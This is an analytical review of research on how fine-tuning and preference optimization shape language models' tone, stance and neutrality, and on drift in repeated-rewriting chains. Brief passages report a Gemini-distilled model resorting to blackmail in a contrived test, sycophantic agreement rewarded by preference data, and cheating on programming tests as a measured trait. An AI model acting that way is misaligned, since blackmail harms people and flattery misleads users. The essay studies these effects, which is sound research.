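These three tasks differ in more than freedom, so Perez and colleagues ran another set of chains in which Llama3-8B always had to write a new text inspired by the old one. They varied only how much change the prompt requested, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attraction for every property except length, for which a request for radical change has no clear meaning. Five rewordings of each original instruction made little difference, so the amount of freedom seems to matter much more than the exact words.

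Raising the sampling temperature in chains of Llama3-8B similarly strengthened attraction for the "rephrase" and "take inspiration" tasks, but not for "continue". Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness loosens a task's constraints, which has little effect on "continue" because that task has few constraints to begin with.

All of these chains used tuned models, so they do not isolate the effect of tuning, but they do give an effect size to compare it with. Switching the instruction from "rephrase" to "take inspiration" raised the positivity endpoint by about 0.3, whereas the change from base to tuned model was too small for Perez and colleagues to call it a clear shift. If both results are right, the instruction affects the final tone more than fine-tuning does. But tuned models also differed from one another under the same instructions. The position for positivity was 0.20 to 0.70 lower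 for Llama3-8B than for GPT-4o-mini, and either pretraining or tuning could explain the difference.

### The base and Instruct versions of two models

Perez and colleagues directly compared the base and Instruct versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. They published the results as a bar chart, with no table of values or statistical test, so the directions of the differences are clearer than their sizes.

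| Property | Endpoint after tuning | Attraction after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | No clear shift | Stronger |
| Positivity | No clear shift | No change reported |
| Difficulty | Higher | Weaker |
| Length | Lower | No change reported |

Perez and colleagues suggest that the base models already matched human preferences on toxicity and positivity, possibly because developers had curated the pretraining data, which would have left tuning more to change in length and difficulty. They attribute the changes in attraction strength to how much people agree in their preferences. Nearly everyone dislikes toxic text, so tuning strengthens the attraction toward harmless text. Tuning weakens the attraction toward a particular level of difficulty, which came from the pretraining data, because people differ over how difficult a text should be.

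This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of alignment fine-tuning than any other chain experiment, because the models in each pair share the same pretraining. But it tests all the stages of fine-tuning together, so it cannot show which one was responsible. There are also plausible alternatives to the explanations that Perez and colleagues offer.

#### Toxicity has a floor

A toxicity score cannot fall below 0, and the tuned chains ended almost exactly there. The credible intervals for the differences between the six tuned models' attractor positions all lie within 0.01 of zero. If the base chains also end near 0, tuning cannot noticeably lower the position, however strongly it penalizes abuse. Any effect would then have to appear in the attractor's strength, where Perez and colleagues did find one.

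Tuning can noticeably change the final texts in a chain while barely moving the attractor. Suppose that a base model's line is final = 0.001 + 0.30 × initial, and its tuned version's line is final = 0.001 + 0.05 × initial. Both attractor positions round to 0.001, but a comment that starts with a toxicity of 0.90 ends at 0.27 in the base chain and at 0.05 in the tuned one.

The toxicity result is therefore better evidence for an effect of tuning than the unchanged endpoint suggests. Curated pretraining data isn't needed to explain why the base model's chains also end at low toxicity. Most of what people write is not abusive, so a base model that drifts away from an abusive opening will usually end up writing something civil. Testing a base model trained on unfiltered text could separate the two explanations, because its chains should end at higher toxicity if curation is the cause.

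Still, the evidence is thin. Abstracts and news articles are rarely abusive, so the toxicity slope probably depends almost entirely on the five comments. Perez and colleagues repeated their main analysis with 100 starting texts and found similar values, but only for the tuned Llama3-8B.

#### Base models may not have followed the instructions

The study's appendix gives one set of instructions and describes no separate way of prompting the base models. The base models may have received the same requests as the tuned models and continued the text even when asked to rephrase it.

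In that case, a base model in effect continues the text in all three tasks, while the tuned model rephrases when told to. This difference alone would make attraction look weaker after tuning, because among the tuned models, attraction was 0.22 to 0.42 weaker in rephrase chains than in continue chains. Attraction for difficulty could therefore be weaker after tuning because tuned models do the task and so stay closer to their input.

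This explanation also fills a gap in the one that Perez and colleagues offer. If half the raters prefer simple text and half prefer difficult text, their ratings roughly cancel out, which would leave the base model's attraction unchanged. To weaken the attraction, training has to reward something else, such as staying close to the difficulty of the input, and learning to follow a rephrase instruction has that effect.

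For toxicity, by contrast, tuning made attraction stronger. Better instruction following should have preserved more of the original abuse in rephrase chains, so this result is harder to dismiss. Differences in instruction following could still affect it, however, because a base model that continues an insulting comment may well add more insults, whereas a tuned model that rephrases it can tone it down.

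If tuning also strengthens the attraction for toxicity in chains that use the continue task, failure to follow instructions is unlikely to explain the effect. Perez and colleagues do not discuss the effect separately for each task.

#### The positivity score could hide a change

VADER, the word-list program used to calculate the positivity score, converts the total $x$ of a text's word ratings to $x/\sqrt{x^2+15}$. A text with a total of 2 scores 0.46, while a text four times as long with the same mix of words has a total of 8 and scores 0.90. Tuning shortened the final texts, so an unchanged score may mean that the tuned models' texts contained a higher proportion of positive words. In very long texts, the score is close to 1 or −1 and differs little between mildly and extremely warm texts.

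For Llama3-70B, the two clusters add to the problem because they can cancel out in the fitted position. If its base chains ended at 0.9 and −0.9 in equal numbers and tuning moved them to 0.3 and −0.3, the fitted position would be 0 before and after, even though the texts had become far more neutral. The full distributions of final scores would show whether anything like this happened.

#### Length and difficulty

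The shifts in length and difficulty look more like changes of style than of stance. Shorter texts with longer sentences or longer words are consistent with an assistant that gives compact, formal answers, whereas an open-ended base model has no clear point at which to stop.

It would help to compare the size of these shifts with the ordinary differences between tuned models. Perez and colleagues tested those differences, but their test is of little use for length. They assumed in advance that effects are about one unit in size, which for length means a single character. The resulting intervals are about as wide as that assumption alone would make them, so the data hardly influenced them.

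Odd outputs can distort these measures too. In one "continue" chain, Mistral-7B wrote 12 hashtags at one step and 283 at the next, and by step 45 the text was almost entirely hashtags and short slogans about inclusive design. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis. The model was tuned, so tuning does not reliably prevent a chain from degenerating.

The study did not measure hedging, balanced framing or the position a text takes on a disputed question, so it cannot show whether tuning makes chains more cautious or more neutral about moral and political claims. A chain could turn a firm opinion into a list of considerations on both sides without changing any of the four measures.

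### Chains that preferred bad news

Tuned models do not always favor pleasant content. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to summarize each story and make it shorter, omitting information if necessary. They ran five three-step chains per story.

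One story followed a young woman flying to Australia who was moved to business class but also sat near a man with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative details than of the positive ones. The story also had ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. The summaries made such details negative more often than they left them open or made them positive.

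The largest effect concerned danger. In consumer reports on products such as a running shoe, ChatGPT kept injury warnings at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements. It kept complaints that involved no danger, such as that the fabric might smell, at a rate only seven points higher than neutral statements.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the training data. People like to pass on threats, gossip and bad news, so human writing contains a lot of them, and a model trained on it learns the same preferences. They mention reinforcement learning from human feedback as a feature of ChatGPT-4, but OpenAI had already used it to train the first ChatGPT. The preference for bad news therefore either persisted through tuning or came partly from it.

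Tuning is a plausible source of the result on danger. Along with the consumer reports, the models were told that a friend wanted to buy the product, and a helpful assistant should mention sprained ankles before smells. The experiment didn't include a base model, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from this kind of helpfulness and how much from pretraining.

These findings are consistent with the low toxicity that Perez and colleagues observed. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tracked which facts survived, while the toxicity score measures how a text expresses them, so a civil summary can consist entirely of bad news. In the rephrase chains of Perez and colleagues, the spread of positivity also stayed close to that of the starting texts.

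The difference in chain length also matters. Most of the change in the ChatGPT chains happened at the first step, and the summaries were nearly stable after that, but three steps are too few to rule out a slow drift in the opposite direction.

In the much longer Gemini chains of Ghafouri and Ferrara, anxiety survived far better than disgust, in the sense of moral condemnation. After 100 steps, 96% of anxious posts about a new job still read as mainly anxious. Only 4% of the posts that expressed disgust still did, while 61% had turned hopeful and 33% anxious. A single positivity score would miss this difference, which matters for which moral stances could survive. These chains also lacked a base model, so the loss of disgust may come from tuning, pretraining or the instruction to share the important parts.

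### Two-step loops in repeated paraphrasing

Some chains get caught in a loop. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* had eight tuned models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. Each step produced ten candidates, and the one to which the model assigned the highest probability became the next input. A sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, ended up alternating between a version in which it "serves as a safeguard" and one in which it "acts as a protection".

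The study measures such loops by comparing each paraphrase $T_i$ with the one two steps earlier:

$$\tau=1-\text{average of } d(T_i,T_{i-2})$$

Here $d$ is the share of characters one would have to change to turn one text into the other. A score of 1 means that every second text is identical. Llama3-70B scored lowest, at 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83.

The paraphrasing instruction explains much of this two-step looping. A paraphrase has to keep the meaning and change the wording, and the text from the previous step meets both conditions. The model cannot see that text but tends to return to it. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required a text different from both, the loops grew to three steps. Other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth, also produced two-step loops.

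Tuning may still make the loops tighter, because a model with less varied answers will return sooner to the few wordings it produces most often. When four different models took turns, the others' paraphrases became more predictable to one of them as the chain went on. The models evidently share some tendencies, which could come from similar pretraining data or from similar tuning. An experiment with base models could distinguish these explanations, but *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* doesn't include one.

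When a chain loops near its starting text, it keeps exchanging synonyms, so the text's tone and stance stay the same. This may partly explain why attraction in rephrase chains was weak and why a higher temperature made it stronger. More randomness makes a chain more likely to escape the loop and continue toward the attractor.

Random sampling also delayed the loops in the chains of Geng and colleagues, which supports part of this account. But when GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs with some randomness, exact repetition of the full paragraph was uncommon within 50 steps, although single sentences often recurred. Most texts in the study by Perez and colleagues were longer than a sentence, so exact loops can explain only some of what they found.

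### What later chain studies have repeated

The comparison of base and tuned models used Mixtral-8x7B, released in December 2023, and Llama3-70B, released in April 2024, both of which are now well behind the best models. Later researchers have repeated other parts of the work with newer models, but apparently not this comparison.

The evidence is strongest for the influence of the instruction. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked the meaning of texts as a model repeatedly processed its own output. Repeated paraphrasing made the texts converge in meaning. Other instructions made the same model cycle between several kinds of text or drift without settling, so whether an attractor formed depended on the instruction.

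Newer work also confirms that chains settle on a kind of text more readily than on exact wording. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), a model repeatedly revised a draft and soon reached a group of similar versions that it preferred. The revisions made the text clearer and more concise without losing technical meaning. This result is consistent with an effect of tuning, since assistants are trained to write clearly, but it doesn't show that tuning caused the convergence.

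Ghafouri and Ferrara came closest to measuring stance. They wrote texts that each gave four arguments, two for and two against, about either allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family houses or inviting a controversial speaker to a university. After 100 steps, the chains had kept 19% of the key content of the arguments in favor and 20% for those against. Persuasiveness mattered more than side, with strong arguments keeping 25% of their content and weak ones 14%. When each chain carried only one argument, the advantage of strong arguments shrank for housing and disappeared for the speaker.

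On these two questions, a tuned model reduced the range of arguments without clearly favoring either side. A base model might do the same, since a strong argument may survive because people repeat it more often in the text that both models learned from. Two policy disputes are a narrow sample, and arguments about them are easier to present evenly than a condemnation of cruelty. A model may favor one side of a moral question before it is used in a chain, depending on the stance it acquired in training.

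## Which stage of training sets a model's stance

Researchers can find out where a model's stance comes from by saving a copy after each stage of training and asking every copy the same questions. In small open models, the largest shifts usually happen during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT made these models much more neutral when the example answers they learned to imitate were neutral. Preference optimization on ordinary data then made them somewhat less neutral.

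### Stance at successive checkpoints

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights each, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They selected 550 questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. The questions all call for a judgment and cover 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

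At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or be neutral, where "neutral" included answers that avoided the question. Bhatia and colleagues averaged these estimates to get the model's share of each stance on each topic. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat the scoring on 25,000 answers, it chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of them.

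Each SFT run used one of two datasets. WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 invented tasks with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. About two thirds of that increase came from a drop in answers opposing immigration, and the rest from a drop in answers supporting it. Fine-tuning on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supporting share by 15 points. The WildChat shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Bhatia and colleagues saved their first checkpoint at about that point, so the shift may have happened sooner.

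Qwen3-4B's answers illustrate such a shift. Asked whether to close the gates and stop immigration, the base model answered no and praised the skills and perspectives that immigrants bring. The version trained on WildChat first said that an AI has no personal opinions, then gave the arguments for both sides. The version trained on Alpaca rejected the idea, much as the base model had.

Training on WildChat raised the neutral share on every topic in all four models, by between 0.10 and 0.76. For Llama-3-3B, the average increase was 0.41 with WildChat and 0.02 with Alpaca. Dataset size is unlikely to explain this gap, because the model had processed about 64,000 WildChat examples by the first checkpoint, compared with about 140,000 over three passes through Alpaca.

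The content of the answers is a better explanation. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for conversations that resembled their questions and scored each one's stance. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. The models had moved toward the stance of the answers they were trained on, although both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

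Because the WildChat and Alpaca versions of a model share the same base, this experiment isolates the effect of SFT on stance. It also shows that SFT does not by itself make a model neutral.

### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of answers with one answer in each pair marked as better. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. For PPO, they first trained a scoring model on the same pairs.

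For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, DPO tries to minimize

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the SFT model, than the rejected one. Suppose both answers decline to take sides and differ only in how clearly they are written. Making neutral answers more probable in general would raise both terms by about the same amount and barely change the loss. Training on this pair would therefore push the model toward clearer writing, with almost no effect on its stance.

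Most pairs in the standard datasets seem to be like this. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances, and they report that preference optimization caused "minimal to no value drift". Their figures for Llama-3-3B are less clear-cut:

| Topic | Change in neutral share from SFT on WildChat | Further change from PPO | From DPO | From SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
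| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the results on abortion, where SFT had a far larger effect. On climate change, however, SimPO undid nearly all of the neutrality SFT had added, and support for climate action rose by 0.27.

All nine changes were also away from neutral. This may be because the ratings in UltraFeedback reward helpfulness, and an answer without an opinion is not very helpful to someone who asked for one. These results, though from one dataset, count against the idea that preference optimization by itself makes models neutral.

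### Training on opposed stances

Bhatia and colleagues built their own preference data to test the algorithms on pairs of answers that differ mainly in stance. For 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, they had a Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and another opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as preferred in one set-up and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

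| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

So preference optimization can overturn a stance from SFT if the data push hard enough. (The main text of *Value Drifts* gives the 0.46 as a rise in support for immigration, but the appendix lists it under opposition, which fits the set-up.)

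Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already favors, but shifts the model only partly toward one it does not. This holds for Qwen3-4B, where the preferred stance gained an average of 0.44 over the 11 topics when it was support and 0.23 when it was opposition. It doesn't hold for Llama-3-3B, where the averages were 0.42 and 0.49. Supporting answers may have had less room to grow in that model because they were probably already common on some topics. But opposition to abortion gained 0.90, so at least 90% of the model's answers on that topic ended up opposing it, which is more than a partial shift.

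They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its SFT version. Yet PPO had a large effect on models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca. In one case, opposition to progressive economic and social policies rose by 0.54. (The appendix prints the same magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B, probably through a copying error, so this is evidence about one model.) PPO's effect may also be small because it can only reward answers the model gives. After SFT on WildChat, a model rarely opposes anything, so PPO has few opposing answers to reinforce.

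Unequal learning rates also weaken the comparison between algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues used the recommended settings for each algorithm, so the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two. SimPO moved the models less than DPO did, even though it has no KL penalty or reference model to limit the change. I expect DPO's lead to be much smaller at equal learning rates.

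Penalizing one side can make a model more neutral even if the preference data contain no neutral answers. When Bhatia and colleagues used SimPO to train Qwen3-4B to prefer answers opposing gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, support fell by 0.23 and the neutral share rose by 0.23, while opposition did not rise. DPO had a similar effect on the same model's answers about climate change, where support fell by 0.37 and the neutral share rose by 0.28. Most of the probability lost by supporting answers went to neutral ones, which the model already gave readily.

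### Evidence from larger models

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The company's interpretability team applied SFT with Gemini's usual data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared the resulting models with the finished ones, which had also gone through RL and other training. The two groups scored similarly on a range of tests, including how they handled dilemmas about an AI's proper conduct, how often they refused harmless requests and how often they cheated on programming tasks.

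None of these tests measured stance on a disputed moral or political question, so the agreement with Bhatia and colleagues is only indirect. The team published no scores for the models before SFT, and it credits the effect to pretraining and SFT jointly. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone. The team also warns that the finding may not carry over to other model families or to later versions of Gemini.

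Preference optimization looks more important in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which studies whether models agree with what a user has just said. The study includes the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, from the same family of open models as Olmo 3. In that model, agreement with a stance in the question rose most sharply at DPO, where the effect went from 19 to 42 points. Training after the base stage also increased agreement in the three other models the study followed from stage to stage, including the smaller OLMo 3 7B. This doesn't contradict the results of Bhatia and colleagues, because their questions mostly ask for the model's own answer, without a user's opinion to agree with. Giving its own answer and agreeing with a user may depend on different stages of a model's training.

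*Digital Pantheon* (2026) disagrees more directly. It describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained to argue on behalf of political parties. The paper claims that SFT adds only a partisan style and that a model under pressure falls back on encyclopedic neutrality. DPO was therefore added, with neutral answers among the rejected ones. The paper gives this claim as the reason for the design but reports no measurement to support it.

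In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well each method changes an existing stance. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the US choose different answers. They first used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B political leanings ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each copy again on mixtures of the two parties' answers.

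A second round of SFT could bring every copy back to an even split, always with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on an evenly mixed dataset left the copies close to where they had started. Undoing a strong leaning with DPO required data in which the other party's answers were a clear majority. Some copies never reached an even split with GRPO, a form of RL, whatever the mixture.

These results fit those of Bhatia and colleagues better than the reasoning in *Digital Pantheon*, though multiple-choice answers from an 8B model are very different from a political debate. Liu and colleagues also removed leanings they had only just given their models, and neutrality that a commercial assistant has acquired over several stages of training may be harder to change.

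Pretraining, rather than fine-tuning, may determine which side a model takes when it takes one. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances of OLMo models on a set of policy issues with those in their training documents. The correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model, and it was 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. On each issue, the documents leaned the same way at every training stage and differed only in how strongly, so the correlations can't show which stage was responsible. The base Qwen3-4B's defense of immigration also suggests a role for pretraining, since the model took that side before Bhatia and colleagues trained it.

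Much of the direction of a model's opinions may thus come from pretraining, while SFT strongly influences how often the model expresses them.

### How a model can inherit neutrality

The neutral answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned as an assistant. A developer who fine-tunes a base model on these conversations passes that neutrality on without any new preference training. A checkpoint study of the new model will trace its neutrality to SFT, which can be correct for that model even if preference optimization or safety tuning originally produced the neutrality in GPT-3.5.

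The same problem affects the Gemini result. Another reader asked what Google DeepMind counts as SFT, and whether it includes training on the outputs of a model given special instructions. If an SFT dataset contains answers from a model trained with RL, then RL has indirectly influenced the new model.

Imitating a tuned model doesn't always make a model neutral, though. OpenAI had also tuned text-davinci-003, and training on its answers in Alpaca made models more supportive. Alpaca and WildChat differ in their prompts as well as in their teacher (the model that wrote the answers), so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

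A follow-up experiment did separate them, for traits other than stance. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, with answers from different teachers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the new model picked up two habits of the Gemini family. It often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. With Olmo's original answers to the same prompts, the habits largely disappeared.

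The team then tried to remove the model's doubts about the date by changing the training data only for the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the doubts. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect, evidently because the model picked up the habit from the remaining Gemini answers. If neutrality behaves the same way, a developer could delete every political question from an SFT dataset and still end up with a neutral model. However, the model's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong stayed about the same whichever teacher wrote the answers.

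Liu and colleagues showed that models can pass on opinions this way too. They took pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models with opposite leanings on party, education or religion, and had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: language puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on those answers. In every combination, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', although the datasets contained no explicit opinion questions.

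Models can also exaggerate the opinions they learn. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a model's answers leaned further toward the majority view than its training data did, at least on questions that the data covered. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. If each model's answers became the next one's SFT data, a modest majority could grow into near unanimity over a few generations. That growth would come from repeated retraining, which is different from drift in a transmission chain.

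### Answers to questions and steps in a chain

All of these experiments scored single answers rather than chains, so it is uncertain whether their results apply to chains. This is partly because "neutral" covered two kinds of answer in the training data. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, Bhatia and colleagues found that 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced account. A habit of declining to give an opinion on abortion doesn't obviously apply when a model is rephrasing somebody else's opinion. The balanced answers are the likelier source of drift in a rewriting chain, but they made up only about 27% of the WildChat conversations on these topics.

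Even a model that always gives balanced answers to questions might rewrite a one-sided text faithfully, so the two switching rates that determine where a chain ends can't be calculated from the model's share of neutral answers. The shifts in the WildChat experiment are large enough that even a weak effect on rewriting could matter over many steps, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

How easily the prompt sways a model may matter as much as the model's own stance. In one test, Liu and colleagues added a line to the prompt that attributed the opposite answer to some source. Models that had seen an even mix of opinions in both rounds of training switched 21% of the answers that the line contradicted. Models that had first learned one party's views and then returned to an even split switched between 1% and 4%. Both groups divided their answers about equally between the parties when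 asked directly. In a chain, the incoming text might sway the first group much more, so its chains would keep their starting stance for longer.

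## What preference data and developers' rules reward

The worked example of a rewriting chain assumed that neutral outputs get double weight. The real weights depend on how people and programs score a model's answers, and several audits have measured which answers they favor. The people who compare answers, called raters, slightly favor agreeable ones, and some groups also favor optimism. Raters mark down hedging on ordinary questions but like balance on contested topics, provided the answer has some substance.

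### Reading a dataset before a model trains on it

Developers train on preference pairs directly, as in DPO, or first use them to train a reward model, which gives answers a score meant to predict raters' choices. Either way, a model can learn any property that tends to accompany the preferred answers, even one the raters didn't care about.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for such properties, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, a small neural network found roughly 32 recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and a language model described each one in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

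These effects are correlations, and some are misleading. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the center or on the left. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. A model trained on their choices might still learn to avoid the subject.

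In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit of this kind predicts what training does. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT examples in Dolci, the open data behind Olmo 3, and then applied DPO with Dolci's preference pairs. The differences between preferred and rejected answers predicted how the model's own answers changed at DPO, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect) for properties measured across the whole dataset and 0.58 for predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt. Comparing the same model before and after DPO isolates the effect of that step. The results suggest that audits are a fair guide to how preference training changes answers, though neither study had models rewrite text in a chain.

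### Positive wording and agreement

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That came to about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. One of the smaller models scored "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" near the top and slurs and words for violent crimes at the bottom.

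That ranking is no surprise given the question. The more useful result is that the reward models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, and that a negative version of the question reversed this. So the models do not simply add a fixed bonus for cheerful words. The formula for a chain's endpoint assumed that each output has the same weight whatever the input was, and that assumption looks doubtful for tone.

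With full answers, the preference for positivity depends on who is rating. Movva and colleagues found that optimistic framing without criticism raised an answer's win rate by 12 points in the Community Alignment dataset. A critical stance that emphasized harms lowered the win rate in that dataset but raised it in data from Reddit. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on partly opposite preferences.

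Agreement with the user is easier to measure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer in three datasets agreed with the user's claims. The datasets were HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public; and Community Alignment. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

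| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Raters often preferred agreement when the user was right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not broadly teach models to flatter people. But for contested moral claims, the preference for agreement was above average in every dataset. If a tuned model treats a text it is rewriting the way it treats a user's claim, this preference would help each text keep its stance. In the worked example, a reward for keeping the input's stance slowed the chain but did not change its endpoint.

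Agreement is also different from warmth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with a false claim and praising the person who made it as distinct behaviors. An answer can accept an angry claim in an angry tone, so the figures on agreement provide little evidence about whether training makes texts more pleasant.

Users may push developers further toward validation than paid raters do. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, where chance would give a third. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025)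 also found a clear preference for unconditional validation, and warns that this gives developers a reason to supply it. In a transmission chain, however, the model has nobody to validate unless the instruction mentions a reader.

Bhalla and colleagues showed in two ways that training itself changes these behaviors. After DPO on Dolci, their model more often adopted the framing of speculative physics questions instead of correcting it. In separate tests, they also planted cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence in the training data. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to show it, and for 5% of the DPO prompts they added pairs in which only the preferred answer showed it. This was enough to induce each trait. The experiment shows that a tone can spread from a small part of the training data to a model's answers in general, although ordinary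 preference data are less uniform than the planted examples.

### Flatter summaries, and a puzzle about the KL penalty

Summarizing a text is more like a step in a transmission chain than answering a question is. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, first with SFT and then with PPO or DPO. They scored the sentiment of the summaries and calculated its variance, which is low when the summaries have a similar tone. They report that the PPO or DPO stage lowered this variance by 30% to 40%.

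Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the reward-trained ones more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1 against 3.4 for the SFT model. This rating matters because the variance would also be close to zero if every summary were mildly cheerful.

The explanation that Krasitskii and colleagues give is harder to accept. They blame the KL penalty, arguing that it suppresses emotional words because these are relatively rare. Their main evidence is that variance fell as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ rose:

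| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 0.210 | none |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The trend is the opposite of what would be expected. A stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its SFT version, so the variance should return to 0.210 when $\beta$ is large enough.

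Suppose the SFT model describes an event as "deeply concerning" in 30% of its summaries and uses a neutral phrase in the rest, and the neutral phrase earns 0.1 more reward. Under the formula for ideal reward training, the odds of the neutral phrase grow by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. The emotional phrase drops to 5.5% of summaries when the penalty $\beta$ is 0.05, 13.6% when it is 0.10, and 20.6% when it is 0.20, so a higher penalty preserves more of the original emotion.

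The penalty also does not push the model to use fewer emotional words than before, because a word that the trained model uses exactly as often as the SFT model did incurs no penalty, however rare it is. The penalty can stop a reward from adding emotion, but a reduction below the SFT level has to come from the reward or from a side effect of the training procedure. The variance could in principle fall over part of the range before rising again, for instance if the reward favors extreme texts when the penalty is weak, but even then the penalty would not be removing the emotion.

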